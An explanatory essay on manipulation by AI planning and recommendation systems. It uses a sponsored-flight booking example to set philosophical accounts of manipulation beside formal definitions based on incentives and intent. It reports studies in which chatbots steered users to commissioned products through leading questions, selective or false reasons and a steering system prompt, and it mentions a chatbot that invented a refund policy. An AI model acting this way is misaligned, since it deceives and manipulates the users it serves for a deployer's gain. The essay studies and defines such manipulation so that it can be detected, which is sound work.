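# Manipulation by planning and recommendation systems: formal definitions, company incentives and methods of detection

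## The parties, the systems and a running example

Planning and recommendation systems are programs that help people choose. A planner works out a sequence of steps, such as an itinerary, toward a goal. A recommender picks a few items from a large stock of films, posts, hotels or flights. Many systems now do some of both and explain their suggestions in ordinary language. The user often pays nothing for the advice, and the company that runs the system earns money from other sources, such as commissions or advertising. Some of the user's choices are then worth more to the company than others.

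Steering is influencing a choice in a direction that benefits the company or someone who pays it. The term is neutral, since the product that earns a shop the most may also be the one that suits the customer best. Manipulation is a narrower and more contested idea, roughly influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. Philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers have tried to define when steering becomes manipulation, and experimenters have begun to measure how much steering occurs.

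The problem is older than chatbots, but advertising has now reached them too. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reports that in May 2025 Google extended ads to the desktop version of AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries in its search results, and that in January 2026 OpenAI began piloting ads in ChatGPT.

### User, deployer, sponsor

The user is the person who receives the plan, recommendation or explanation and acts on it. The deployer is the company that runs the system and sets its objective or instructions. If a travel site builds its booking assistant on a language model rented from OpenAI, the travel site is the deployer and OpenAI is only a supplier. The sponsor is a third party, such as an airline, that pays the deployer when users choose its product.

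Research on recommenders has long used a similar division. In *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation*, Burke (2017) distinguished three parties: consumers, who receive the recommendations; providers, who offer the recommended items and gain when a consumer picks them; and the platform, which built the system and usually takes a share of any payment. Users are Burke's consumers and the deployer is the platform. Sponsors are only some of the providers, because many airlines sell through a booking site without paying it extra.

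Burke assumed that the system should ultimately maximise the platform's own interest. That interest partly depends on serving the other parties, since a job seeker who gets useless recommendations or an employer who gets unsuitable candidates may move to a competing site. The platform therefore has a reason to please its users, but only as far as this is profitable.

### Two flights to Mumbai

A booking assistant is helping a user get from New York to Mumbai. It can offer two flights, and price is the only difference between them that the user cares about. The cheaper flight costs $600 and earns the deployer no commission. The more expensive flight costs $1,300, and its airline, the sponsor, pays the deployer 10% of the fare.

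| | Cheap flight | Dear flight |
|---|---|---|
| Price to the user | $600 | $1,300 |
| Commission to the deployer | $0 | $130 |
| Left for the airline | $600 | $1,170 |

The example is a fixed version of one that Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* to test 23 language models. Of these, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The sponsored fares ran from $1,200 to $1,500 and the other fares from $500 to $699, with commissions of 1, 10 or 20% in the trials that stated one. The flights were close substitutes, since all left New York within an hour and a half of each other and all but one made a single stop. Full equivalence is an idealisation because, as Wu and colleagues concede, real travellers care about connections and arrival times. It is useful because it leaves the user no reason to want the more expensive flight.

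A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is for some party. Two parties can have different utility functions over the same outcomes. Wu and colleagues wrote the user's utility from buying a ticket as (V − c) / w, where V is what the trip is worth to the user, c is the price and w is the user's wealth. They wrote the company's utility as B + rc, where B is its ordinary profit on the sale and r is the commission rate. The flights are equivalent, so V is the same for both and drops out of the comparison. If B is also the same, switching from the cheap flight to the expensive one costs the user $700 and earns the company $130, or about 19 cents for every extra dollar the user spends. Dividing by wealth makes the loss of utility larger for a poorer user. The $700 is 35% of the wealth of someone with $2,000, and 0.35% for someone with $200,000.

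The user sees the two prices, if the assistant shows them, but not the commission. *Balancing Consumer and Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2022), which simulates the trade-off between the two kinds of value, treats it as realistic that users do not know profit margins. It also does not assume that more expensive products have higher margins. In the booking example, the more expensive airline happens to be the one that pays the commission. If the $600 airline paid it instead, steering would save the user money.

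### What a planner does

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) gives the standard definition of a planning model, which has five parts: a set of statements that can be true or false, a set of actions, an initial state, a goal and a cost for each action. A state records which statements are true at a given moment. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which make some statements true and others false. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if carrying it out from the initial state reaches the goal, and optimal if no other valid plan has a lower total cost.

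In the initial state of the trip example, the user is in New York without a ticket. The goal is for the user to be in Mumbai. The action "fly" has the precondition that the user has a ticket. There are two valid plans, because the user can buy either the cheap ticket or the expensive one and then fly. If the cost of buying a ticket is its price, the plan with the cheap ticket is optimal because it costs $600 instead of $1,300.

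Suppose the deployer sets the costs and counts every sale as $200 of handling expense, less any commission. Buying the cheap ticket then costs $200 and buying the expensive one costs $70, so a planner that is working correctly returns the expensive flight as the optimal plan. An optimal plan is one with the lowest total cost under the costs the planner was given, but a user will probably assume those costs are the user's own.

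A user's mental model consists of their beliefs about the task and about the system's options, costs and goals. Sreedharan and colleagues stress that whether people can understand an explanation depends on what they already believe, which is why a physician explains a diagnosis differently to a patient than to a colleague. If a user has never heard of the cheap flight, their mental model contains only one valid plan, the expensive flight, which is therefore optimal in that model.

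### What a recommender does

A recommender is a rule that gives every available item a predicted score and shows the user the items that score highest. The social network X has published the code behind its For You feed, which at its core works this way. A model estimates how likely the user is to engage with each post in various ways, and the post's final score is a weighted combination of those estimates. The formula used in 2023, when the network was still called Twitter, was much the same. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the system multiplied each predicted probability by a weight and ranked posts by the sum.

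Somebody has to decide what the score predicts. Suppose the booking site estimates that 50 in 100 users would buy the cheap flight if the assistant put it first, and 20 in 100 would buy the dear one. A recommender that scores by the chance of a purchase picks the cheap flight. One that scores by expected commission gets nothing for the cheap flight and 0.2 × $130 = $26 for the dear flight, so it picks the dear one. The predictions about the user are identical in the two cases. (A deployer that also counted its ordinary profit on each sale would have to set the lost bookings against that $26.)

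Two further terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system improves by trial and error. A policy specifies which action the system takes in each situation it could face, or the probability of each action. A reward is a number the system receives after acting, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a content recommender in these terms. At each step, the recommender observes the user's state, chooses which posts to show and receives a reward.

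Utility measures how good an outcome is for a party, while reward is whatever number the deployer chooses to use in training. If the booking assistant's reward is the commission, that reward does not include the user's $700.

The period over which training adds up the reward also matters. If it counts only today's booking, the expensive flight brings in $130. If it counts a year of visits, a user who leaves after one overpriced ticket lowers the total, and a user who has come to think of $1,300 as the normal fare raises it.

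### Why a recommending chatbot is also an explainer

In *TourMart*, a proposed method for auditing travel chatbots, Liu (2026) describes how online travel agents such as Booking, Trip.com and Expedia have moved from ranked lists, which recommend mainly by position, to conversational agents that reduce a page of options to one sentence of advice. Hotels and airlines still pay these companies at different rates. On a list, a "sponsored" tag can mark one entry out of ten, and the user can discount that entry. Liu argues that a single sentence of prose has no place for the tag.

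A chatbot might tell a user, "I'd go with the 4.40, it has an easy connection." The first half of the sentence is a recommendation, equivalent to the top slot of a list. The second half is an explanation, which the chatbot presents as the reason for the choice. The user can't check either half because the chatbot doesn't show the other options separately.

A deployer can still influence what a chatbot picks, what it says about the pick, or both. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested chatbots that recommended books, with and without a persuasive objective. It found that chatbots without one described sponsored and other books in indistinguishable language. Chatbots with one gave the sponsored books longer descriptions and warmer praise, and attached caveats to the rest.

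It can do so in plain English. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. The deployer directs the model through a system prompt, a block of instructions that the user normally never sees. One prompt that Wu and colleagues wrote told the model to "try to guide customers towards purchasing flights from our sponsoring partners". That instruction works roughly like a commission term in a scoring formula, except that it doesn't specify how hard the model should try or by what means.

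### Five things the assistant could do

Wu and colleagues draw on the philosopher Paul Grice's norms of cooperative conversation and on American advertising law to list seven situations in which a chatbot's help to the user conflicts with its value to the company. Five possible actions of the booking assistant cover most of these situations. If the user ends up buying the more expensive flight, the user is $700 worse off and the deployer $130 better off whichever action the assistant took, so any difference in kind between the actions must lie in how the assistant brought about the purchase.

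The assistant could recommend the more expensive flight without giving a reason. The commission might have caused the recommendation, but so might a mistake or a guess that this user likes large airlines. To find out, it would help to know what the assistant recommends when the other airline pays the commission.

The system could show both flights and their prices, but list the more expensive one first. Behavioural scientists call a change in presentation a nudge if it predictably alters people's choices without removing options or much changing their costs. Ordering the list this way raises the question of where nudging and persuasion stop and manipulation starts.

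The assistant could ask a leading question before showing any flights, such as whether the user would prefer an airline with a strong reputation or is only looking for the lowest fare. The assistant makes no claim by asking this, but the answer gives it a reason to recommend the more expensive flight, and a user who has just said they prefer reputable airlines may keep acting on that preference. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) is entirely about which questions a shopping agent chooses to ask. Leading questions raise the problems of determining when a system changes what its users want and whether users notice the influence at all.

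The assistant could give a selective reason for recommending the expensive flight, saying truthfully that this flight makes only one stop but leaving out that the cheap flight also makes only one. The user would naturally infer that the cheap flight makes more. In a starker example from Carroll and colleagues, someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane tells the friend about real recent crashes. It is hard to say when an explanation made entirely of true statements is misleading. The same problem arises for planners, since a planner that justifies its plan must choose which facts about the task to mention.

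It could also falsely claim that the expensive flight is the only one with seats left. In the book study, fabrication was rare, though slightly more common for sponsored titles. Deception usually means intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver does not hold, so these falsehoods raise the question of what it would mean for a program to intend or believe anything. A case involving Air Canada shows why that question needs an answer. The airline's customer-service chatbot promised a traveller a refund policy that did not exist, and the company eventually had to honour it. The traveller relied on the false statement, but it did not steer anyone toward something that made the company money.

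## How manipulation differs from persuasion and nudging

Philosophers usually explain manipulation by comparing it with two clearer kinds of influence, persuasion and coercion. Persuasion offers a person reasons or evidence to weigh, while coercion removes the acceptable alternatives, typically by a threat. Roughly defining manipulation as any other influence is a problem if manipulation is also wrong, as most people think, because we would then have to condemn every influence except rational argument, even dressing well for a date. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, therefore treats which influences are manipulative and what makes manipulation wrong, when it is wrong, as separate questions.

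### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

The old idea that manipulation bypasses the target's reasoning covers too few cases. Subliminal advertising would fit if it worked as people imagine, because a message too brief to notice would make someone want a Coke without any deliberation. Very little else fits. Someone who gives in to a guilt trip, for example, has usually thought about it a good deal. Loosening the condition to include any non-rational influence on deliberation makes it too broad. A photograph of a car wreck may tell drivers nothing new about texting at the wheel, and a smart suit at an interview is poor evidence of what the candidate is like day to day, yet neither seems manipulative.

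The philosopher Moti Gorin offers a counterexample to both versions. James stands to inherit a fortune from Jacques and knows that Jacques would see no reason to go on living if God did not exist. He gives Jacques rational arguments for atheism. Jacques is convinced and kills himself, as James had hoped. If James manipulated Jacques, he did so by appealing to Jacques's reason.

On the trickery account, a manipulator tries to induce a faulty mental state in someone. Deception is a special case in which the faulty state is a false belief. Noggle's 1996 version adds desires, emotions and patterns of attention, each of which can fall short of its own ideal. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not fit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters less to the choice at hand. Shakespeare's Iago, for example, uses hints and a planted handkerchief to give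 Othello a false belief about Desdemona, then uses that belief to enrage him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the account disagree about whether the state must be faulty in the influencer's view or faulty in fact. An honest salesperson who is mistaken could count as a manipulator on the second view but not on the first.

Emotional blackmail is a counterexample to the view that all manipulation is trickery. A friend who threatens to sulk may mean it, in which case nobody is deceived. The pressure account starts from such cases and defines manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Faden, Beauchamp and King describe a doctor who makes it clear that refusing a drug will upset the doctor, and an intimidated patient who takes it without being convinced. But Iago hardly pressures Othello, so most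 philosophers who hold the view say only that such pressure is one way of manipulating. Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers more cases, but it doesn't explain why both count as manipulation. Noggle (2025), in *Manipulation*, argues that all ordinary manipulation, including nagging, induces a mistake.

### Hidden influence, indifference and disrespect

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), written with digital platforms in mind, defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a person's weaknesses to steer their decisions toward the manipulator's ends. An influence is hidden if the target is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. One of the paper's examples is a leaked Facebook document that an Australian newspaper reported on in 2017. The document was about using teenagers' posts and activity to detect when they felt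 "stressed" or "useless". Facebook denied that the purpose was to target advertisements. An advertisement timed to such a moment would fit the definition even if all its claims were true.

A guilt trip can be manipulative even when its target recognizes it. In an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father who thinks New York is too dangerous keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels guilty and cancels, though she may know what he is doing.

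In *(Online) Manipulation* (2022), Michael Klenk instead defines a manipulator as someone who aims to get a person to do, think or feel something by some method, and disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it. The father fits this definition if he chose guilt because it works. So does the politician in another of Gorin's cases, who gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks arguments will win the election. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), Klenk compares this disregard to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Unlike a liar, who intends to communicate something false, a bullshitter does not care whether what they say is true.

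Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, replaces the requirement that someone intend the influence with the requirement that the influence have a function. YouTube's "watch next" recommender has the function of keeping people watching, and showing viewers a reason to watch plays no part in how it picks a video. This account is easy to apply to software, but it is so broad that it also covers the candidate who chose a smart suit for its effect. Klenk replies that he uses "manipulation" as a neutral word, and that much of it, such as the ways parents get small children to do things, is probably permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to this move in general because someone still has to say which manipulation is wrong.

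The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2025), in *Defining Manipulation*, proposes that manipulation is influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". One example he gives, in The Guardian's *Why we need a right not to be manipulated* (2025), is drip pricing, in which a company quotes a low price, waits for the customer to commit, and then adds the other charges. His earlier definition, in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), was influence that "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" that capacity. He included "sufficiently" to avoid condemning a friend's cheerful tone of voice or a graphic campaign against texting while driving.

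Both wordings require a judgement of degree, which Sunstein accepts. He finds it harder to account for people's attraction to certain foods, or to each other, which properly involves no deliberation but which someone could still tamper with through associations and vivid pictures. He grants that his definition may not cover every case of manipulation. He also held in 2015 that manipulation requires an intentional manipulator, so his account would exclude a recommender that learned to hook people without anyone intending it, while Klenk's would include it.

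### Nudges that inform and nudges that rely on inertia

Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler introduced the word "nudge" for a subtle, non-coercive influence meant to help people choose better. In Sunstein's restatement of their definition, nudges steer people in particular directions but also allow them to go their own way. A subscription that takes one click to start and an hour on the phone to cancel is not a nudge, because it makes leaving much harder than staying.

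Some nudges inform people, such as a calorie label or a note in the booking assistant that a fare is $700 above the cheapest one. Others work through inertia, inattention or a quick emotional reaction. A default rule determines what happens if people do nothing, and it is powerful because so many people do nothing. Sunstein (2016), in *People Prefer System 2 Nudges (Kind Of)*, uses psychologists' terms "System 1" for fast, intuitive thinking and "System 2" for deliberate thinking. He classes defaults and graphic warnings as System 1 nudges and statistical information as a System 2 nudge. Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, also consider whether the nudge is transparent, which gives four types. A pre-ticked insurance box beside the price works openly through inertia. The order of a list of flights works through inattention, and few users would suspect a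 motive behind it.

Accurate information can also be manipulative, because someone chooses what to include. Suppose officials warn people that skipping some precaution will triple their risk of dying from heart disease, when the risk rises from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. Sunstein considers this warning at least mildly manipulative, even though it is true. He is less concerned about a campaign that stresses what people lose by wasting energy instead of what they would gain by saving it, because they can still work out the overall effect.

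A booking assistant has to put some flight at the top, but its deployer is still responsible for choosing the order by commission. Defenders of nudging often reply that some influence is unavoidable, as when a surgeon has to mention either the 90% survival rate or the 10% death rate first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a man on a packed subway train on his way to a job interview. He cannot help bumping into people, but that does not excuse him for bumping a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The analogy is imperfect, as the entry acknowledges, because a shove is wrong in itself and a list order is not. It still shows that an influence is not excused just because some influence was unavoidable.

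### The same five cases

The accounts are easier to compare on fixed cases:

- A country registers every adult as an organ donor, announces this widely, and lets anyone opt out with a short form.
- Cigarette packets carry a photograph of a diseased lung. The danger is real.
- An advertisement for the $1,300 flight bears the word "sponsored" and shows an elegant couple boarding. The user knows who paid for it and how such pictures work, and buys the ticket anyway.
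- A human travel agent earns a commission on the $1,300 flight, does not mention it, sincerely but wrongly thinks the flight is better, and gives the customer honest reasons.
- The booking assistant opens with its leading question about reputation or low fares. The deployer chose the wording because it sells the sponsor's flight.

These are the verdicts under each definition, using the looser form of the bypassing account and the influencer's own standards for the trickery account.

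| Is it manipulation? | Donor default | Frightening warning | Labelled advertisement | Sincere adviser | Leading question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trickery | No | No, if the fear fits the risk | Only if the picture misleads | No | Yes |
| Pressure | No | No | No | No | No |
| Hidden influence | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Indifference | Yes, if chosen only because it works | Depends why officials chose it | Yes | No | Yes |
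| Disrespect for deliberation | Probably not | Probably not | Mildly | No | Yes |

The leading question counts as manipulation on every account except the one based on pressure, though for different reasons. The two flights are equivalent, so the question fixes the user's attention on a difference that should not matter. The user also can't easily discover why the assistant asked it. And the deployer chose the wording to increase sales, without caring whether it would help the user see a reason for either flight. The question also involves some pressure, since the user may feel awkward about going back on their answer.

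The sincere adviser does not count as a manipulator under any of these accounts except the objective version of the trickery account, which is met because the customer ends up with a false belief. But sincerity is not a complete defence. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a person can manipulate through a mixture of intent and recklessness, without being aware of it. An agent who never compares the two flights, because the commission makes them reluctant to, seems close to manipulating in this way.

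Under the indifference account, whether the cigarette warning is manipulative depends, oddly, on why the ministry chose the photograph. A ministry that printed it because it shows smokers what smoking does would not be manipulating anyone, but a ministry that printed the same photograph because it tested well would be. A smoker could not tell from the packet which reason the ministry had.

The disagreement is sharpest over the donor default. Klenk explicitly counts officials as manipulative when they choose a nudge because it is effective, without trying to give people any insight. Sunstein regards nudges as generally transparent and not manipulative. Yet his article in The Guardian lists, among manipulative practices, companies automatically enrolling customers in a programme that costs money and does nothing for them. Both defaults rely on inertia. Sunstein seems to distinguish them by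 what people know and would accept, since his proposed rule would stop companies billing people on terms they never actively agreed to, unless they would clearly have agreed if asked. That rule is sensible for consumers, but it also depends partly on whose interests the default serves, which can't be determined from the mechanism alone.

### Must manipulation be hidden?

Susser and colleagues and Klenk disagree about the labelled advertisement. Klenk himself sets out the best argument for requiring hiddenness before attacking it. If the target sees the influence and goes along willingly, it is hard to say what went wrong, and if the target sees it and goes along unwillingly, the case looks like coercion. Requiring manipulation to be hidden distinguishes it from both cases.

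Klenk's reply begins with counterexamples. Zaire is an expert in online marketing who does not plan to have children. As she nears 30, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision. Zaire may still not notice the moment when a picture of a baby shifts her feelings, so Klenk adds a case in which nobody misses anything of that kind. In the Second World War, Japanese propagandists promised good treatment to African American soldiers who defected. Those soldiers knew it was a trick, but the propagandists hoped that white soldiers would not realize the African American soldiers knew. The resulting distrust led the army to withdraw the African American units.

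His other argument does not rely on intuitions about cases. If manipulation has to be hidden, then a salesman's appeal to a car buyer's pride is not manipulation if the buyer sees through it. Whether the salesman manipulated anyone would depend on how alert the buyer was. It would also be tempting to fight manipulation by educating buyers and leaving the salesman alone.

A defender of the hidden-influence view can answer the second argument by requiring only an attempt to hide, so that the salesman manipulates whenever he tries to conceal what he is doing. Klenk points out that Susser and colleagues rejected this version, reserving the word "manipulation" for influence that stays hidden, but others can adopt it. It still does not cover Zaire or the father's guilt trip. The counterexamples seem strong enough to show that hiding is a common means of manipulation but not a necessary one. Klenk's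 alternative has its own problems: it may make coercion a kind of manipulation, and he concedes that it risks classifying generative AI systems as manipulative too broadly.

Whether manipulation must be hidden determines what a deployer can achieve through disclosure. If it must be, an advertisement stops being manipulative once users understand its label, but if Klenk is right that it need not be, the advertisement is still manipulative, however users respond to "Sponsored" labels in experiments.

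### Must manipulation harm?

Barnhill's definition comes close to requiring that manipulation work against the person's self-interest. It says that manipulation makes someone fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways that are typically, or in the present context likely, not in that person's self-interest. Sunstein objects that a seller can manipulate you into buying a car that you end up enjoying. Barnhill has a fair reply, because her definition concerns what usually follows from falling short in that way, and one lucky buyer does not refute it. Manipulation intended to benefit the person is harder to fit into her definition. Someone might manipulate a friend out of sending a text that would revive an abusive relationship. Most people would approve, but would still think it better to have reasoned with the friend if that could have worked. The method seems to count against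 manipulation even when the result is good.

A defender of the harm condition could count the loss of autonomy as the harm. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, a second 2019 article by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, treats that loss as a deeper injury than any economic one. But if all manipulation damages autonomy by definition, the harm condition no longer distinguishes any cases. The philosopher Sarah Buss also disputes the premise that manipulation damages autonomy, arguing that the target still makes the choice.

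Klenk reaches the same conclusion with a version of *Othello* in which Desdemona really has been unfaithful. Othello's belief would then be true, but he could still complain about how Iago brought him to it.

Harm remains a good reason to worry about manipulation. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives the argument from welfare: a manipulator replaces the choice of the person who has to live with the outcome, and who probably knows most about it, with the choice of an outsider. The booking site may have no idea whether $700 is a rounding error to this user or a month's rent. Harm is weaker as evidence that manipulation took place. When the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller described various sales practices as manipulative, the writer Sarah Skwire accused them of inferring it from purchases they themselves considered irrational, and of contempt for the decisions of people poorer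 than they were. Some travellers who pay $1,300 may simply like the airline. (Formal definitions for AI systems treat hiddenness and harm as two of four axes, beside incentive and intent.)

### Whom the influence serves

In *Nudging and Choice Architecture* (2015), Sunstein argues that some nudges are objectionable because the people behind them have illicit ends, while some well-meant interventions are objectionable because they are manipulative. The booking assistant can have either fault without the other.

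Suppose the assistant shows both flights with their prices in equally large type, lists the $1,300 flight first, and states beside it that the airline paid for the position. Some users will take the first option out of habit. This nudge serves the deployer at the user's expense, but it is not manipulation on the trickery, pressure or hidden-influence accounts. Klenk would presumably disagree, because the deployer chose the order because it sells. Now suppose the $600 airline pays the commission instead, and the assistant asks whether the user is a sensible traveller or the sort of person who throws money away on brand names. The assistant is playing on the user's vanity and hiding the purpose of its question, which is manipulative even though it saves the user $700 and also benefits the deployer.

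Who does the nudging also affects what people can do about it. *The Power to Nudge* argues that governments can feasibly make their nudges transparent and put them under democratic control, and raises concerns about private companies that nudge opaquely and without such control. Voters can press for the repeal of a donor default, but users of a booking site have no vote on the order of the flights and usually can't see what determined it.

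Barnhill doubts that it is always productive to ask whether an online influence really is manipulation. According to Jongepier and Klenk's summary in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), she advises working out what concern people are expressing when they use the word, and then asking whether the influence is a problem for that reason. With the sincere travel agent, the concern is a financial interest that the customer doesn't know about. The leading question raises that concern too, along with a second one, because the deployer designed it to make an irrelevant difference look important.

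## Formal definitions of manipulation by an AI system

Philosophers define manipulation with words such as "aim", "hide" and "weakness", which are hard to apply to a program that learned its behaviour from sales data. Carroll and colleagues wanted a notion that applies even when nobody at the company meant to manipulate anyone. They found four conditions that recur in earlier definitions: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

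A system has an incentive to influence a user if changing the user raises the reward it receives in training. It has intent if its behaviour can be explained as planning toward some objective. Covertness is the degree to which the user is unaware of how the system is trying to change what they do, believe or want. Harm is the extent to which the influence leaves the user worse off. Carroll and colleagues found difficulties with both requiring and measuring each condition.

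### Incentives as paths in a causal diagram

The usual tool for finding incentives is a causal influence diagram. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. An arrow from A to B means A directly affects B. Decision nodes stand for the system's choices, utility nodes for what its training maximises, and structure nodes for everything else that matters. An arrow into a decision node shows what the system knows when it decides, and no arrow leaves a utility node.

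The booking assistant's decision is which flight to recommend. The recommendation affects what the user believes about the flights, the belief affects what the user buys, and the purchase determines the commission:

recommendation → user's belief → purchase → commission

According to Everitt and colleagues, a system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if influencing X is a means of changing the system's utility. Formally, the system has this incentive if, for some other decision d, E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U] under every optimal policy, given what the system knows. E[U] is the expected utility of the system's optimal decision, and E[U(X_d)] is the expected utility if the system made that same decision but X took the value it would have had under d.

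As before, recommending the $1,300 flight sells it to 20 in 100 users and earns an average of $26 in commission. Suppose nobody buys it without the recommendation. If the assistant still recommended this flight, but users held the belief they would have formed had it recommended the $600 flight, nobody would buy the expensive flight and the average commission would fall to zero. The assistant therefore has an incentive to control the user's belief.

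Everitt and colleagues also proved that a diagram allows such an incentive on a variable exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through that variable, to a utility node. An analyst can therefore spot a possible incentive without knowing the numbers. But a path guarantees only that some numbers would produce the incentive. For example, the diagram could look the same if users ignored everything the assistant told them, even though the assistant would then have nothing to gain from their beliefs. The path also doesn't show how strong an incentive is.

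Whoever draws the causal diagram has to choose the nodes and know which ones affect which. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system may not divide the world up as people do. A model trained on sales figures may contain nothing that corresponds to "the user's belief", so its planning may not look like planning to influence anyone, even if it does influence people.

### Good advisers have the same incentive

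Suppose the deployer stops rewarding commission and instead gives the assistant one point for every satisfied buyer. The diagram stays the same, except that satisfaction replaces commission at the end. If the assistant recommends the cheap flight, and 50 in 100 users buy it and are pleased, the average reward is 0.5. If those users instead believed what they would have believed after a recommendation of the expensive flight, and only 20 in 100 bought anything, the average reward could be at most 0.2, so this assistant also has an incentive to control the user's belief.

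Any useful adviser has an incentive to influence people, because advice works by changing what they believe. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that orders maths exercises to change what students believe about mathematics. It would be useless if it did not pursue that incentive. The presence of such an incentive therefore doesn't distinguish manipulation from good advice.

An AI system can manipulate people without having an incentive to do so. Language models learn from novels and internet text that contain plenty of manipulation, so a chatbot may reproduce a high-pressure sales pitch even if its training never rewarded one. Conversely, a system with an incentive to manipulate may never do so because its training was too short or its data too limited.

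Finding incentives is still useful because a designer can change them. Everitt and colleagues discuss a recommender that is rewarded for clicks and could get more by changing users' opinions. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original preferences. Changing users' opinions would then not increase the recommender's reward, but showing them what they like still would. The separate model has to predict what users would click if earlier posts had not influenced them.

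This redesign works less well for an adviser, because it protects all of a user's beliefs from influence, including the false ones. If a user wrongly thinks the cheap flight makes three stops, the prediction would have the user keep that belief. An assistant rewarded on the basis of that prediction would gain nothing by correcting the mistake.

### Would the assistant have acted otherwise?

Intent might be a better basis for a definition, because it concerns what a system's actions are for. Most formal definitions of intent use the same counterfactual test, which is whether the agent would still choose the action if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. In an example from *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024), Alice waters her plants and they grow. She intends to make them grow, because she would no longer want to water them if they were guaranteed to grow anyway.

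Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, describe an agent by its utility function and the probabilities it gives to different causal models of the world. On their definition, an agent intended an action if it performed it, had an alternative, and expected no alternative to turn out better. It intended to affect a variable if some alternative would have been at least as good as the action once the variable was fixed at the value the action would give it. When an agent acts for several reasons at once, the definition uses the smallest set of variables that together pass this test.

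To intend a particular outcome, an agent must intend to affect the variable, and must also think the outcome possible and expect no other possible value of the variable to be better. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death.

The booking assistant intends to sell the expensive flight, because if the sale were guaranteed, recommending the cheap flight would earn it just as much. It also intends the user's belief, as a means to the sale, because recommending the cheap flight would earn it just as much if that belief were guaranteed. But it doesn't intend the user's $700 loss. If the user were certain to lose $700 anyway, for instance through a bank charge, the assistant would still recommend the expensive flight for the commission.

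This last verdict depends on how the modeller defines the variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate this with a case in which someone diverts a runaway trolley into one man so that his body stops it before it hits five others. If "the trolley hits the man" and "the man dies" are separate variables, the person who diverted it intended only the collision, but if they are a single variable, that person intended the death. Likewise, if a modeller treats "the user buys the expensive flight" and "the user loses $700" as one variable, the assistant intends the loss. The modeller would have some reason to do this, since the commission is a share of the fare.

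Which outcomes count as intended also depends on the alternative used for comparison. The assistant intends to earn both the ordinary profit on a ticket and the commission if the alternative is selling nothing, but only the commission if the alternative is selling the cheap flight, which brings in the same ordinary profit.

Ward and colleagues found a further problem with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention. They describe a video recommender that gets its highest possible reward when viewers fall asleep with the app running. This sometimes happens, but the recommender can't cause it. Under the definition, the recommender still intends people to "watch" only when they are asleep, because that is the best outcome it considers possible. Ward and colleagues avoid this result by assessing intention separately in each set of circumstances and counting only outcomes that the agent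 believes its own action causes.

The formal test fixes chosen outcomes, in chosen circumstances, at the values the agent's own policy would have produced. The agent intended those outcomes in those circumstances if some alternative policy would then have at least as much expected utility as the agent's own, and if fixing any smaller selection of outcomes or circumstances would not be enough. For example, if 5 of the 20 people who buy the expensive flight are loyal to its airline and would have bought it anyway, the assistant intentionally caused only the other 15 purchases.

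They also proved that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a path from its decision to its utility, which is also the condition for a control incentive. Unlike a control incentive, intention depends on what the agent actually does. An assistant that recommends the cheap flight despite the commission on the expensive one has an incentive to sell the expensive flight but does not intend to.

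Intention has the same weakness as incentive, however. In another version of the video example, a recommender can keep a viewer watching either with the genre they like or with addictive content, and both policies earn the maximum reward. Ward and colleagues call the first policy "helpful" and the second "manipulative", but under both the recommender has the same intention, to keep the viewer watching. Their results differ only for a hypothetical viewer whom addictive content does not tempt, who would keep watching under the helpful policy but not under the manipulative one. This comparison seems closer to what people mean by manipulation than the system's intention does, but someone still has to decide which temptations the hypothetical viewer should resist.

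### Side effects that the assistant foresees

Concluding that the assistant did not intend the user's loss may seem too lenient. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) draws on criminal law, which also recognises oblique intent, or intent toward a nearly certain side effect of what someone is trying to do. The standard example is a person who blows up a plane to collect the insurance and does not care whether the passengers die.

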